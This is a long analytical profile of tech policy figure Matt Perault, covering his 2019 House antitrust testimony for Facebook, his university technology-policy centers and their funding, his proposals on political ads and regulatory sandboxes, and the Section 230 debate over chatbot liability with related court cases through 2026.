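# Matt Perault's path from Facebook public policy through Duke and UNC to AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz

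## Facebook, 2011–2019, and the antitrust testimony to Congress

Matt Perault heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a US venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and lobbies on AI policy. He graduated from Brown University in 2002, earned a master's in public policy from Duke University in 2008, and holds a law degree from Harvard. Before working in technology, he was a consultant at the World Bank, a clerk at the federal trial court in Washington, and counsel to the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up in 2008 to oversee the bank bailout. He joined Facebook in 2011 and left in 2019 to run a technology policy center at Duke. He then moved to UNC-Chapel Hill, where the Center on Technology Policy opened publicly in April 2022, and later to Andreessen Horowitz.

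### The policy job

Public policy staff at large technology companies follow bills and investigations, work out what position the company should take, and put that position to legislators and regulators. In 2016, when Perault ran a policy team in Washington, he told The Brown Daily Herald, the student newspaper of his old university, that the team shaped Facebook's position on subjects such as cybersecurity, law enforcement and human rights. He said the team wanted governments to see the value of Facebook's products and to avoid constraints that "limit the scope of innovation".

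He had started with Asia policy strategy in 2011 and took over global policy development in 2013, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. He also oversaw policy for the messaging service WhatsApp, the virtual reality company Oculus and Facebook's AI research group, the chairman said at a 2019 hearing (House Judiciary Committee transcript, *Online Platforms and Market Power, Part 2*, 2020). His work therefore included AI years before ChatGPT, but in interviews about his time at Facebook he talks mostly about surveillance and competition.

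The first issue was government surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed secret National Security Agency (NSA) programs, and early press accounts gave the impression that the agency could directly access technology companies' data. Perault later told Sehgal in *BPR Interviews*, a series in Brown's student political magazine, that this was false. He said the NSA sent individual requests and the companies complied with the lawful ones. Facebook tried to correct the story, but its main strategy was to press for narrower surveillance powers through a coalition it formed with other companies. According to Perault, principles from this work ended up in the Cloud Act, a US law on government requests for data. Facebook wanted Congress to legislate on surveillance because the new rules would bind the government, whereas the rules under discussion by 2019 would bind Facebook.

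### The testimony of July 16, 2019

In June 2019 the House Judiciary Committee opened an investigation into Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, and on July 16 its antitrust subcommittee heard one witness from each. US antitrust law allows a company to be big, or even to hold a monopoly, but not to get or keep a monopoly by means other than competing well. The issues for Facebook were therefore whether it had monopoly power and whether it had protected that power by buying rivals, above all Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. David Cicilline, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said in opening the hearing that Facebook took over 80 percent of global social media revenue and that 46 of its 92 acquisitions had involved actual or potential competitors.

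Facebook sent Perault, a policy director, while Amazon and Apple sent lawyers who had worked on antitrust for the federal government. *Testimony of Matt Perault* (Perault, 2019) dealt mostly with the first question, and first listed rivals including Twitter, Snapchat, Apple's iMessage, Pinterest, Skype, Telegram, YouTube and Amazon. It discussed TikTok separately, as an app less than three years old that had been downloaded more than a billion times and was the most downloaded iPhone app of 2018. Perault also said that users had more than 80 apps on their phones and could drop any of them.

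Perault then turned to advertising, Facebook's source of revenue. He said that more than 92 percent of advertising happened off Facebook and that the company received less than a quarter of new US online ad spending. The first figure is less informative than it sounds because it appears to cover all advertising, including print and television, and almost any single seller would have a small share of that total. Facebook's share could be just under 8 percent by the first figure and nearly 25 percent by the second, which covers only new online spending. Neither figure measures how many alternatives people have for keeping up with friends and family, which was the market the subcommittee had in mind.

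He then argued that no company's lead was safe because barriers to entry were low. A new app needed few staff and little capital, its makers could rent computing power instead of building data centers, and the app stores gave them a worldwide audience at once. His argument describes the cost of launching a service well but leaves out network effects. People join a social network because their friends are on it, so a rival with better software can still fail to attract anyone. Cicilline had raised this point in his opening statement.

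Perault said that established companies help the young companies they acquire to thrive by providing money, know-how and staff, and that Instagram and WhatsApp had more room to innovate inside Facebook than they would have had alone. He offered no figures for the claim about innovation, which is close to untestable because nobody can observe what an independent Instagram would have become.

Perault ended his written testimony with two points that he left out of the five-minute oral version. He argued that size helps in dealing with terrorism, misinformation, hate speech and harassment, because a company as big as Facebook could put 30,000 people on safety. He also said Facebook would "welcome an updated regulatory framework" for those same problems, and under questioning he extended the offer to privacy and to moving data between services. He did not invite any rule that would limit the company's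 size or its acquisitions.

Perault presented AI to Congress as evidence of innovation and never as something to regulate. He said Facebook had put nearly 20 percent of the previous year's revenue into innovation, with AI among the main areas. One result, PyTorch, a software toolkit for building and training AI models, was free for anyone to use, "lowering the barrier for other companies to create AI technology". He also named two smaller free releases: Pythia, a framework for models that combine vision and language, and AI Habitat, a simulator in which researchers train virtual robots. These releases showed that Facebook was investing and also suggested that a dominant firm could help newcomers. Perault later wrote about competition in AI, in 2023 and 2024.

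### The questioning

Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, asked whether Facebook devoted any resources to identifying promising startups or innovative apps that it did not own. "Not to my knowledge, no," Perault replied. When pressed, he said that Facebook did study the competitive landscape and bought companies that would help it innovate. Jayapal brought up tbh, a polling app that Facebook had bought and closed after eight months, and Moves, another purchase it later shut down. She compared these purchases to what economists call killer acquisitions in the drug industry, where a firm buys a rival project to end it. Perault answered that some acquisitions don't work out.

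Hank Johnson of Georgia asked Perault how many times Facebook had changed its terms and conditions in the past year. Perault did not have the data, but said that "we are constantly changing" them. Johnson argued that users who had spent time building a network on Facebook had to accept any new terms because they had no real alternative. Perault denied this. When asked to name Facebook's competitors, he said that many of them were sitting at the witness table with him.

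Joe Neguse of Colorado asked whether Facebook was a monopoly, and Perault said no. Neguse then ranked the world's social platforms by active users. Facebook was first, WhatsApp third, Facebook Messenger fourth and Instagram sixth, so one company owned four of the top six. He next raised a former Facebook rule for outside developers, shown in a document that the UK Parliament had published: "don't replicate core functionality that Facebook already provides". Perault confirmed that the rule had existed and that Facebook had since dropped it. He defended it as one of the "rules of the road" for a platform meant for complementary products. This was probably the most damaging exchange of the afternoon, since it concerned Facebook's conduct as well as its size, and it was hard to reconcile with an opening statement about how much Facebook valued competition.

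Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who testified on the second panel, likened the companies' picture of fierce competition to a "fantasy zone". He said Facebook had trouble naming its competitors because it had bought them. Perault had named eight rival services in his opening statement and then TikTok, so this was a little unfair to him, but most of the eight were messaging, video or shopping services, and Johnson had asked about social networks. Several others on the second panel took the companies' side, or at least warned against using antitrust law, as IPWatchdog reported.

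### The written reply

A week later, Cicilline sent letters to Google, Facebook and Amazon asking for proper answers. In the press release *Cicilline Criticizes Tech Firms for Evasive Testimony, Requests Answers to Questions* (Office of David Cicilline), he said he was "deeply troubled by the evasive, incomplete, or misleading answers". He left open whether the cause was poor preparation, deliberate evasion or the wrong choice of witnesses. Facebook (2019) replied on July 26 and vouched for its witness, saying early in the letter that Perault worked extensively on competition and routinely briefed regulators and members of Congress.

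| Question | Perault on July 16 | Facebook on July 26 |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the terms change in the past year? | Constantly; no figure | Not at all since April 19, 2018; new terms due July 31, 2019 |
| Does Facebook spend resources on spotting startups? | "Not to my knowledge, no" | It tracks the market with Onavo and outside data, and its Corporate Development program evaluates deals with startups |
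| Does it have a venture capital fund? | Not as far as he understood | No |
| What share of Messenger users do not use Facebook? | No data | Between 1 and 25 percent |

Perault's answer on terms of service is more likely to have come from poor preparation than from evasion, because the truth was better for Facebook than what he said.

Perault's answer on startups is harder to excuse. Onavo, a virtual private network app, routed a phone's internet traffic through its own servers, which let Facebook see which other apps people used and how much. Perault had qualified his "no" and had mentioned studying the competitive landscape, so the two statements are just about compatible. Still, Jayapal had asked whether Facebook put any resources into finding promising startups. A corporate development team that evaluates startups is such a resource, and a company that had made some 90 acquisitions must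 have had people looking for them.

### How the dispute over Facebook's market power went on

In October 2020, the subcommittee's Democratic staff rejected Perault's account in the House Judiciary Committee's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets*. They cited his testimony and later written answers, and concluded that Facebook's own documents did not support the claim that it lacked monopoly power. A presentation for its chief operating officer put Facebook's share of US social media minutes at 95 percent. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote in 2012 that Facebook "can likely always just buy any competitive startups". In a 2018 memo, a senior economist at the company described strong network effects and a market that tips toward one winner. The staff also found that Facebook had used Onavo data to produce detailed reports on rivals' usage for senior executives.

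These documents are much better evidence than anything either side said at the hearing. But the conclusion also depended on how the staff defined the market. They separated social networking, where people keep up with people they know, from social media more broadly, and left out YouTube because people mostly use it to watch videos.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) drew a similar line when it sued Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) in December 2020. It claimed that Facebook competed in "personal social networking" only with Snapchat and a very small app called MeWe, and had kept its monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. After a six-week trial, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). He found that the distinction between social networking and social media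 had by then broken down. Americans spent just 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent on Instagram looking at content from friends. They spent most of the rest watching short videos by strangers that an algorithm picked, much as on TikTok. With TikTok and YouTube included in the market, Meta's share fell below monopoly level.

The ruling only partly vindicates Perault, who had pointed to TikTok as a serious rival when it had been in the United States for about a year. Boasberg held that the FTC could seek to stop only a violation that was happening or about to happen, so it had to prove that Meta currently held monopoly power. The law firm Skadden calls this timing critical to the result in *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025). Another firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, wrote in a summary of the case that Meta won regardless of whether it had held a monopoly when it bought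 the two companies. No court has decided whether Facebook was a monopoly when Perault said it wasn't, and much of what persuaded Boasberg came later, including the shift to short video on Meta's own apps. Facebook added its short-video feature, Reels, in 2021.

The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal. Its spokesman argued that Meta's "staggering market power" was obvious in 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). Meta responded by again emphasizing how little of its feeds now comes from friends, as MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reported in August. In early October, the agency was still urging the appeals court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

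### Leaving Facebook

Perault was at Duke by the autumn of 2019. He came closest to explaining the move in an interview with Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. He said he was grateful for the chance to explain Facebook's perspective to Congress, but that it was hard to develop good policy together in debates that were "very political, very reactive and very angry". Some of that anger arose because members had asked factual questions at the hearing and not received answers.

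Senator Elizabeth Warren, then running for president, had promised to break up the largest technology companies, including Facebook. Perault told Sehgal that such proposals might be good politics, but he doubted they were good policy, because smaller companies would have less to spend on safety and might not protect privacy any better. He also said there was plenty of room for stronger proposals to regulate technology companies, and that developing them was what interested him most about the job at Duke.

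## Two university centers on technology policy, 2019–2024

Perault started at Duke in October 2019 as director of the new Center on Science & Technology Policy. In Duke Today's *Tackling Technology's Unintended Consequences*, he said he wanted to write detailed proposals for "smart regulation", meaning rules that would address people's concerns about technology, leave "sufficient room for innovation" and protect free speech. He also wanted the center to move quickly and take part directly in policy debates. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, the center expanded Duke's teaching on technology policy and ran SciPol.org, a website that tracks legislation, regulation and court rulings.

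Perault had moved to UNC-Chapel Hill's School of Information and Library Science by April 21, 2022, when the university's Center on Technology Policy (CTP) opened. UNC-Chapel Hill's *New Carolina center to craft public policy for a better internet* presented the job as a continuation of his earlier work and gave no reason for the move. Much of the Duke operation came with him. Scott Babwah Brennen, a media researcher from the Duke center, became head of online expression policy, and the only other person on the staff page was an executive assistant (UNC Center on Technology Policy's *About the Center on Technology Policy*). The new center's list of publications also includes work from the Duke years.

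CTP opened with a guide for state lawmakers on regulating online content, *Understanding, Enforcement, and Investment*. Babwah Brennen said the guide gave states practical and legal ways to address the root causes of hate speech, harassment and misinformation. For its first public event, on April 29, the center invited a Virginia state legislator, a UNC law professor, an advocate from the Center for Democracy & Technology and Steve DelBianco of the online-company trade association NetChoice, according to the UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *New UNC Center on Technology Policy*.

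### Political advertising

Perault's first proposal from Duke concerned political ads. In the fall of 2019, Twitter banned ads that mentioned candidates, parties, elections or legislation, and Facebook came under pressure to follow. Perault and Daniel Kreiss, a media scholar at UNC, replied with a New York Times op-ed, which the center later summarized in *Four Ways to Fix Social Media's Political Ads Problem* (2019). They called the ban a mistake and proposed four changes Twitter could have made instead. *How Can Social Media Pave The Way For Better Political Speech?* (Magnus and Stasio, 2019) reports their argument that online advertising helps level the playing field for some candidates. A little-known candidate may be able to afford online ads but not television. The op-ed favored the policy of Perault's former employer over Twitter's, though Kreiss had reached the same view as an academic.

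Facebook barred new political ads in the last week of the 2020 election campaign. The researchers found that the ban probably hurt smaller, poorer and Democratic campaigns most and did little about misinformation. Two years later the company, now called Meta, planned to repeat the ban but had released no data on the first one's effects. Perault and Babwah Brennen (2022) criticized Meta for this in *U.S. Regulation Governing Digital Political Ads Is Broken*. They added that their own assessment might be wrong and that they would welcome any evidence against it.

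They also objected to how little the public could learn about campaign spending. The Duke center found that campaigns sent 94 percent of their digital spending through consultancies, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Researchers*. Campaigns reported these payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but nobody had to report what the consultancies then bought. The center wrote a petition asking the FEC to close this gap, and Perault repeated the request in 2022 and 2023.

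### Generative AI in political ads

In December 2023 the center turned to AI when Babwah Brennen and Perault published *The new political ad machine*. They examined four fears about generative AI: that it would make deceptive ads cheaper and so more numerous, make fakes look more authentic, help campaigns tailor deception to small groups of voters, and worsen bias.

They concluded that people had overstated some of these dangers and understated others. Earlier research suggested that political ads and online misinformation rarely change anyone's mind, though ads can affect turnout and fundraising. Ads probably matter most in small local races, where fewer ads run, voters know less about the candidates and journalists pay less attention. Babwah Brennen and Perault also took seriously the risk that AI models would reproduce racial, gender and national biases.

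This was a review of existing studies, and few of those studies dealt with AI-made ads. If older ads persuaded few people, AI ads may persuade few people too, but only if AI does not make ads much more persuasive, which is exactly what the worried commentators expected it to do. The report acknowledged large gaps in the research, and half of its ten recommendations were about filling them. Perault and Babwah Brennen (2023), in *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI*, summarized all ten:

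| Act on electoral harms | Learn more about AI in ads |
|---|---|
| Outlaw voter suppression | Fund studies of AI ads and of attempts to limit their harm |
| Fund enforcement of existing civil rights law | Run policy experiments |
| Publish plenty of accurate information in local races | Study different rules on who is liable for AI content |
| Fund digital literacy programs | Publish government archives of political ads |
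| Have the FEC advise advertisers on bias | Have campaigns report what their vendors spend on ads |

Campaigns would fill the archives by submitting copies of their ads along with their finance reports, according to Pluribus News' *How to limit AI misuse in political ads*.

Most lawmakers were instead considering watermarks on all AI content, disclaimers on ads that used it, or bans on deceptive AI content. Perault and Babwah Brennen saw little evidence that watermarks or disclaimers would work. They also objected to singling out AI, because it makes little difference to a deceived voter whether a fake was made with AI or Photoshop. At Andreessen Horowitz, Perault has taken the position that law should regulate the use of AI and not its development, which starts from a similar distinction between a harm and the tool that caused it.

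Twenty states adopted disclaimer laws anyway before the 2024 election, according to the American Association of Political Consultants' *Assessing AI Labels on Political Ads in the 2024 Election*. That October, Babwah Brennen, by then at New York University, published a study finding that labels hurt candidates who used generative AI (Marketplace, *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024)). The consultants' association, whose members make political ads, later found that a label made viewers more skeptical even when the ad contained nothing made by AI (Campaigns & Elections, *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*).

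These findings support the case against disclaimers, but for a different reason than the 2023 report gave. Perault and Babwah Brennen had expected labels to have too little effect. The later studies found that labels do affect ads, honest and dishonest alike. A legislator who wants campaigns to avoid AI altogether might consider this effect a success.

The call for archives has held up better. NYU researchers who collected AI-made political content found just 71 examples. In *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, from the university's Center for Social Media and Politics, they complained that nobody could yet measure AI's effect on elections properly.

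### Four model bills

Perault had also been arguing that governments should test technology laws before making them permanent, first with the law professor Andrew Woods in *A Road Map for Tech Policy Experimentation* (Perault and Woods, 2022). He and Babwah Brennen developed the idea in January 2024 in *Experimenting with experimentation* (Babwah Brennen and Perault, 2024). They said that Congress passes few technology laws partly because legislators do not know what a law will do and will struggle to repeal it if it goes wrong. Their example was SESTA-FOSTA, which removed some of the protection of Section 230 to fight sex trafficking. The law harmed sex workers, and it remains in force.

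They proposed policy experimentation, which means trying a rule or an exemption for a limited time, collecting data on its effects, and then deciding whether to keep it. The data could also help a law survive in court. A federal judge had blocked California's child safety law after finding that the state had not produced enough evidence linking its provisions to children's well-being.

Babwah Brennen and Perault use "policy experiment" for a test of a new rule on existing products, and "regulatory sandbox" for a suspension of existing rules so that companies can test new products. They added a hybrid, the "policy product trial", which tests a new rule and new products together. *Translating Tech Policy Experimentation Into Practice* (Perault and Babwah Brennen, 2024) contains four draft state bills along these lines. Two would create sandboxes, one for tools against online violence and one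 for letting users choose what kinds of content they see. A third would test voluntary certification of systems that check users' ages, and the fourth would create a trial of liability rules for generative AI.

Perault had suggested temporary immunity for chatbots a year before the AI bill. Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it creates, even in part, and Perault thought this would exclude most chatbot output. Under his proposal, a company would be protected unless it was "solely responsible" for the content. A company whose chatbot invented a defamatory claim might count as solely responsible.

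A company would submit a separate application for each product to the state's commerce department and pay a $1,000 fee. It would have to describe the product, the harms it might cause, and how the company would limit those harms and end the test. The department would have 60 days to decide, would need the approval of every state agency that regulated the product, and could refuse for any reason.

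An accepted company would be exempt from enforcement of the state's laws on publisher liability (including defamation), consumer protection, privacy and antitrust, but only for the product being tested. It would have to tell users that the product was experimental and that the state was not enforcing these laws against it. The bill requires this notice to be "clear and conspicuous" but allows it to be a line in the terms of service, which few people read.

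The company would propose in its application which data to track. It would send an interim report within 12 months and a final one within six months of finishing. An 11-member committee would include at least two people each from the legislature, state agencies, universities, industry and nonprofits. The committee could demand more records. The company could object within ten days, but the committee would excuse it only if sharing the records posed a significant threat to privacy or security. The committee would report to the legislature every year.

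Each test would last 12 months and could be extended by up to 12 more. The department could stop a test at any time, and the program would expire after four years unless the legislature extended it for a fixed period.

The draft has a serious gap. The "solely responsible" test appears in the bill's statement of purpose but not in the section that grants the relief. That section covers "any enforcement action", while the notice to users says the company is not otherwise immune from civil liability. People who sue for defamation are usually private individuals, so a company could not tell from this text whether it was protected against their suits. Federal law and the laws of other states would still apply. A chatbot is normally available nationwide, so one state's promise might give a company little protection, although the bill lets the department propose agreements with other states.

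The bill is also weaker as an experiment than its name suggests. It requires no comparison group and no measurements from before the test. If a chatbot caused few harms, the committee would not know whether to credit the new rule, the company's precautions or luck. The interim report could also arrive after a one-year test had ended. The authors' summary of the bill gives six months, which makes more sense.

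Babwah Brennen and Perault discussed the objections to sandboxes at some length. Critics fear a race to the bottom in consumer protection, or that a government program will make risky products look safe. In 2019 a coalition of 80 groups opposed a federal sandbox for financial products, which the Biden administration later let lapse. Babwah Brennen and Perault replied that short trials with outside oversight and published reports would limit the harm and make it harder for companies to capture their regulators. Their best evidence for the benefits came from Britain, where one study linked a financial sandbox to a 15 percent increase in the capital that participating firms raised, though this finding does not show how customers fared.

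Utah enacted an AI law in March 2024 and has since run an AI sandbox, which the Foundation for American Innovation examines in *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox*. The model bills, then two months old, probably had little influence on the sandbox, since Utah already had sandboxes for finance, insurance and legal services and another open to any industry. The White House's AI Action Plan and its National Policy Framework for AI also cite AI sandboxes, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2*.

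### The money

When CTP opened, UNC-Chapel Hill named the center's funders: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, Zoom, a Cisco fund for university research, and the Knight, Charles Koch and Tides foundations. The list did not include amounts. The funders included all four companies that sent witnesses to the House antitrust hearing in 2019.

The center says in its ethics statement that "the substance of the Center's work is independent from its funders". It refused money tied to promised positions or advocacy, worked with a UNC office that oversees institutional integrity, and promised to disclose all donors on its website bi-annually.

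Rules like these can stop a company from buying a conclusion, but they do less about the subtler influence that critics describe. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, said in Marketplace's *Is Big Tech using philanthropy to influence universities* (2024) that a company's money may affect which views go unheard, even if nobody speaks in the company's favor. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that technology companies also control much of the data that researchers need. Both criticisms concern universities in general, and neither shows that money changed anything Perault wrote. His criticism of Meta in 2022, when Meta was a funder, is some evidence of his independence, but not strong evidence, since he was asking Meta to accept more advertising as well as to release data.

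His articles about TikTok are a better test, because TikTok was a funder whose survival in the United States was at stake. In January 2023 he attended a private briefing on Project Texas at the company's Washington office. The plan was to move US users' data and content moderation into a separate American subsidiary overseen by the software company Oracle. In *Project Texas*, Perault and Sacks (2023) described the plan in detail, disclosed TikTok's funding of the center and declined to judge whether the plan was good enough.

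A year later he did take a side, complaining in *What Happened to TikTok's Project Texas?* (Perault, 2024) that Congress had dismissed the plan without seriously considering it. The Republican chair of the House committee handling the matter had called the plan a "marketing scheme". Perault wrote that if seven auditors were too few, the government could have demanded three more. He granted that some of the concerns were justified and mentioned reports that TikTok had spied on journalists.

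In May 2024, after Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it, TikTok briefed the center again. In *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?*, Perault (2024) said he was relying entirely on the company's account. He also noted that TikTok had not given the subsidiary an independent board or finished deleting older US data from foreign servers. Both 2024 articles disclosed the funding in the text, so readers can discount his argument if they wish, but they cannot know from the disclosure what he would have written without the money.

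Perault also consulted through Open Water Strategies, according to his biography at the Knight First Amendment Institute and his 2022 article on political ads. Neither names his clients. The three TikTok articles disclose the center's funding but do not mention the consulting, so readers could not check whether a client had an interest in the subject.

### New York University

Perault still directed the center at UNC in August 2024, according to ProMarket's *Matt Perault*. By the end of October, a Center on Technology Policy was operating at New York University. Babwah Brennen is its director, and Perault is a senior fellow. Perault's author note at Lawfare lists the fellowship alongside his job at Andreessen Horowitz.

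The NYU center still focuses on the states. It counted 345 technology laws passed in 48 states in 2025, according to Scott Babwah Brennen of NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Perault's university work encouraged states to legislate on technology, while his current employer, Andreessen Horowitz, wants tighter limits on what they may regulate.

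## Liability and competition in AI: the arguments of 2023 and 2024

While he ran the UNC center, Perault wrote about two national disputes over AI. In February 2023 he considered who is liable for what a chatbot writes. In August 2024 he asked whether Amazon, Google and Microsoft were harming competition by investing in AI startups.

### Why a chatbot might fall outside Section 230

Section 230 is a 1996 US law under which an online service is generally not liable for content that someone else created. If a Facebook user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. The law's term for whoever creates the content is "information content provider", which covers anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it.

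A company that invokes Section 230 in court has to get past three questions, as Perault (2023) explained in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*:

1. Is the defendant a provider or user of an interactive computer service, such as a website or an app?
2. Is the plaintiff trying to hold the defendant liable as the publisher or speaker of the content?
3. Did another information content provider supply the content?

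The defense fails if any answer is no. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a neighbor, and it falsely replies that the neighbor was convicted of fraud, a claim that doesn't appear on any web page. If the neighbor sues for defamation, the first two answers are yes, because the company runs an online service and a defamation claim treats it as a publisher. The third is no because nobody else wrote the accusation, which makes the company responsible at least "in part" for creating it.

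Now suppose a search engine shows a link to a newspaper article with a line copied from it, and the line libels the neighbor. The first two answers stay the same, but the newspaper wrote the line and the search engine only chose and displayed it. The neighbor can sue the newspaper but probably not the search engine.

Perault drew the same distinction, though these examples are not his. He expected courts to hold companies responsible for text that a model drafted or summarized. Companies might keep Section 230's protection if a model only ranked search results or picked out passages to highlight. Justice Neil Gorsuch had suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing that week, and Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, also said in 2023 that it was no defense when ChatGPT created the content, according to Reason.

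### What Perault wanted the law to be

Perault did not welcome the outcome he predicted. He granted that liability would push engineers to build chatbots that were less likely to explain bomb-making or produce racist abuse. But he thought companies would release the technology much more narrowly if any user's prompt could start a long and expensive lawsuit. They might admit only vetted users, or block lawful speech to avoid legal risk. Differing state laws might force them to change a product from state to state or withdraw it from some states. Google and Microsoft could afford the legal costs, but those costs might keep startups out of the market.

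Perault wanted companies to bear costs in line with the harm their products did. One of the two changes to Section 230 he considered was deleting the words "or in part", so that only someone wholly responsible for content would count as its provider. A chatbot company could then argue that it was not wholly responsible because the user had written the prompt. Perault objected that this change would widen the protection of every online platform, when most lawmakers wanted to narrow it. His 2024 model bill revived the idea with a "solely responsible" test, but only for approved AI products and for a limited time.

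Alternatively, Congress could declare that a large language model is not an information content provider when it answers a user's query. This would leave other platforms' liability unchanged, but Perault thought it would protect AI companies too much and give them too little reason to prevent illegal output.

He favored a separate law that would give AI companies narrow immunity and expire after two years. Companies would remain liable in some cases, for example if they were actively involved in federal crimes. The law would let them share data with researchers and would protect both sides when they did. Government-funded audit committees of technologists, academics and community groups would study the models' effects, including whether they harmed marginalized groups or censored particular political views, and might recommend permanent rules at the end of the two years.

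Perault did not say who would compensate people harmed during the two-year experiment, some of whom would have lost their right to sue. He did not expect Congress to pass any of these proposals. He predicted that it would hold hearings but take no action while the courts decided.

### Jess Miers's reply

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by technology companies, answered him in the Techdirt article *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She relied on a court decision that held the roommate-matching site Roommates.com responsible for drop-down menus with allegedly discriminatory options, but not for what users typed into a blank box for additional comments. On this reading, a company loses protection only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Miers likened ChatGPT to the blank box, since users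 can type what they want and OpenAI does not encourage unlawful requests.

Miers also cited *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, in which a federal appeals court held that Section 230 covered the snippets Google generates for its search results. Google's software had run together the listings of two neighboring court cases, so that Colin O'Kroley's name appeared next to the words "indecency with a child", in effect a false accusation. Miers argued that ChatGPT also just reworks what other people have put on the web.

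This argument works for snippets but not for invented facts. The words in O'Kroley's snippet came from an existing page. When a chatbot makes up a conviction, neither the web nor the user has supplied it, and the made-up part is what makes the statement defamatory. The company therefore fails the test that Miers proposed. In the comments under the article, an account that appears to be hers conceded that the remixing argument was not the strongest one, and said it was better to argue that the user creates the content by writing the prompt. That might protect a company whose chatbot polishes a user's own false accusation, but it offers little protection when a chatbot answers an innocent question with a libel.

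Perault's argument is harder to apply when a chatbot rewrites a user's lie. He relied on the words "in part", and the chatbot has certainly created part of the text, but a court that asks who supplied the unlawful element might still protect the company. According to The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*, Louis Shaheen goes further and argues that the wording of Section 230 does protect chatbot companies, but considers this result too broad and harmful.

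Miers and Perault held similar views on policy. She quoted his warning about the costs of liability at length and agreed with it. But she thought courts could prevent those costs under existing law, while he thought only Congress could.

### The law on chatbot liability in late 2026

By February 2026 no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI, according to the Daily Journal article *Defamation by chatbot* (2026), whose author represents a man suing Google. In August, *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, still treated the question as open.

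In March 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in Northern California, came close to deciding whether Section 230 protects AI-generated text. The case was *Bouck v. Meta*. Scammers had advertised Chinese penny stocks on Facebook, and their victims claimed that Meta's advertising tool had used generative AI to write some of the text. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had provided the inspiration, but the language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case in which the victims complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. The law professor Eric Goldman suggests in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that, on one reading of *Bouck*, newly generated text gets no protection.

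Seeborg's two rulings closely match Perault's distinction. *Bouck* also counts against Miers's argument about prompts, since the users there had asked for fraudulent ads. But Seeborg was deciding only whether the victims could proceed, and in June he dismissed their case because, if Meta had helped write the false statements, a federal securities law barred their state-law claims.

In the best-known defamation case, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements that he attributes to its AI products, including false accusations of rape and a felony shooting. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the suit proceed in July (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Google had argued that Starbuck failed to show that other people received the statements, that he suffered damage, or that Google acted with "actual malice", meaning that it knew the statements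 were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Google did not rely on Section 230. It may have had tactical reasons for leaving that defense out of this motion, but it would have had a strong incentive to use it if its lawyers had thought it would work.

The ruling does not mean that Google defamed anyone. Delaware requires only that a claim be conceivable at this stage, so Adams accepted for now a chatbot's statement that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about Starbuck. A chatbot's account of its own activity is poor evidence, especially when the lawsuit is about things the chatbot made up.

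A company can also win without Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the circumstances, including ChatGPT's warnings about errors, gave a reasonable reader no reason to believe the false statement. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the statement would probably be false. But OpenAI won only after both sides had gathered evidence, and Perault worried about that expense. Section 230 is valuable largely because it can end a case early. That advantage has shrunk for services that host users' posts, because a federal appeals court held in *California v. Meta* in August 2026 that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation criticized this limit on appeals in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*.

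Search engines have become more like chatbots. Google now puts AI-written summaries above many of its links. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued in March 2025 after customers canceled contracts because of a false claim in Google's results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state, according to PPC Land. A Munich court has held Google liable for a false AI summary, which it called "a self-contained statement", as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal. German courts do not apply Section 230, but the reasoning is close to Perault's view that a company is responsible for summaries its model writes.

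Many of the other suits concern physical harm, and companies have tended to defend themselves with the First Amendment. In May 2025 a federal judge let most claims proceed against Google and Character.AI over chatbots that families say harmed their children. The judge declined to decide whether chatbot output is speech (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*). Character.AI did not invoke Section 230, an expert told Fortune (2025). OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment, in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

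Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that it said its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Section 230 would probably not help OpenAI much against this allegation even if Miers were right about chatbots, because OpenAI made the safety claims itself.

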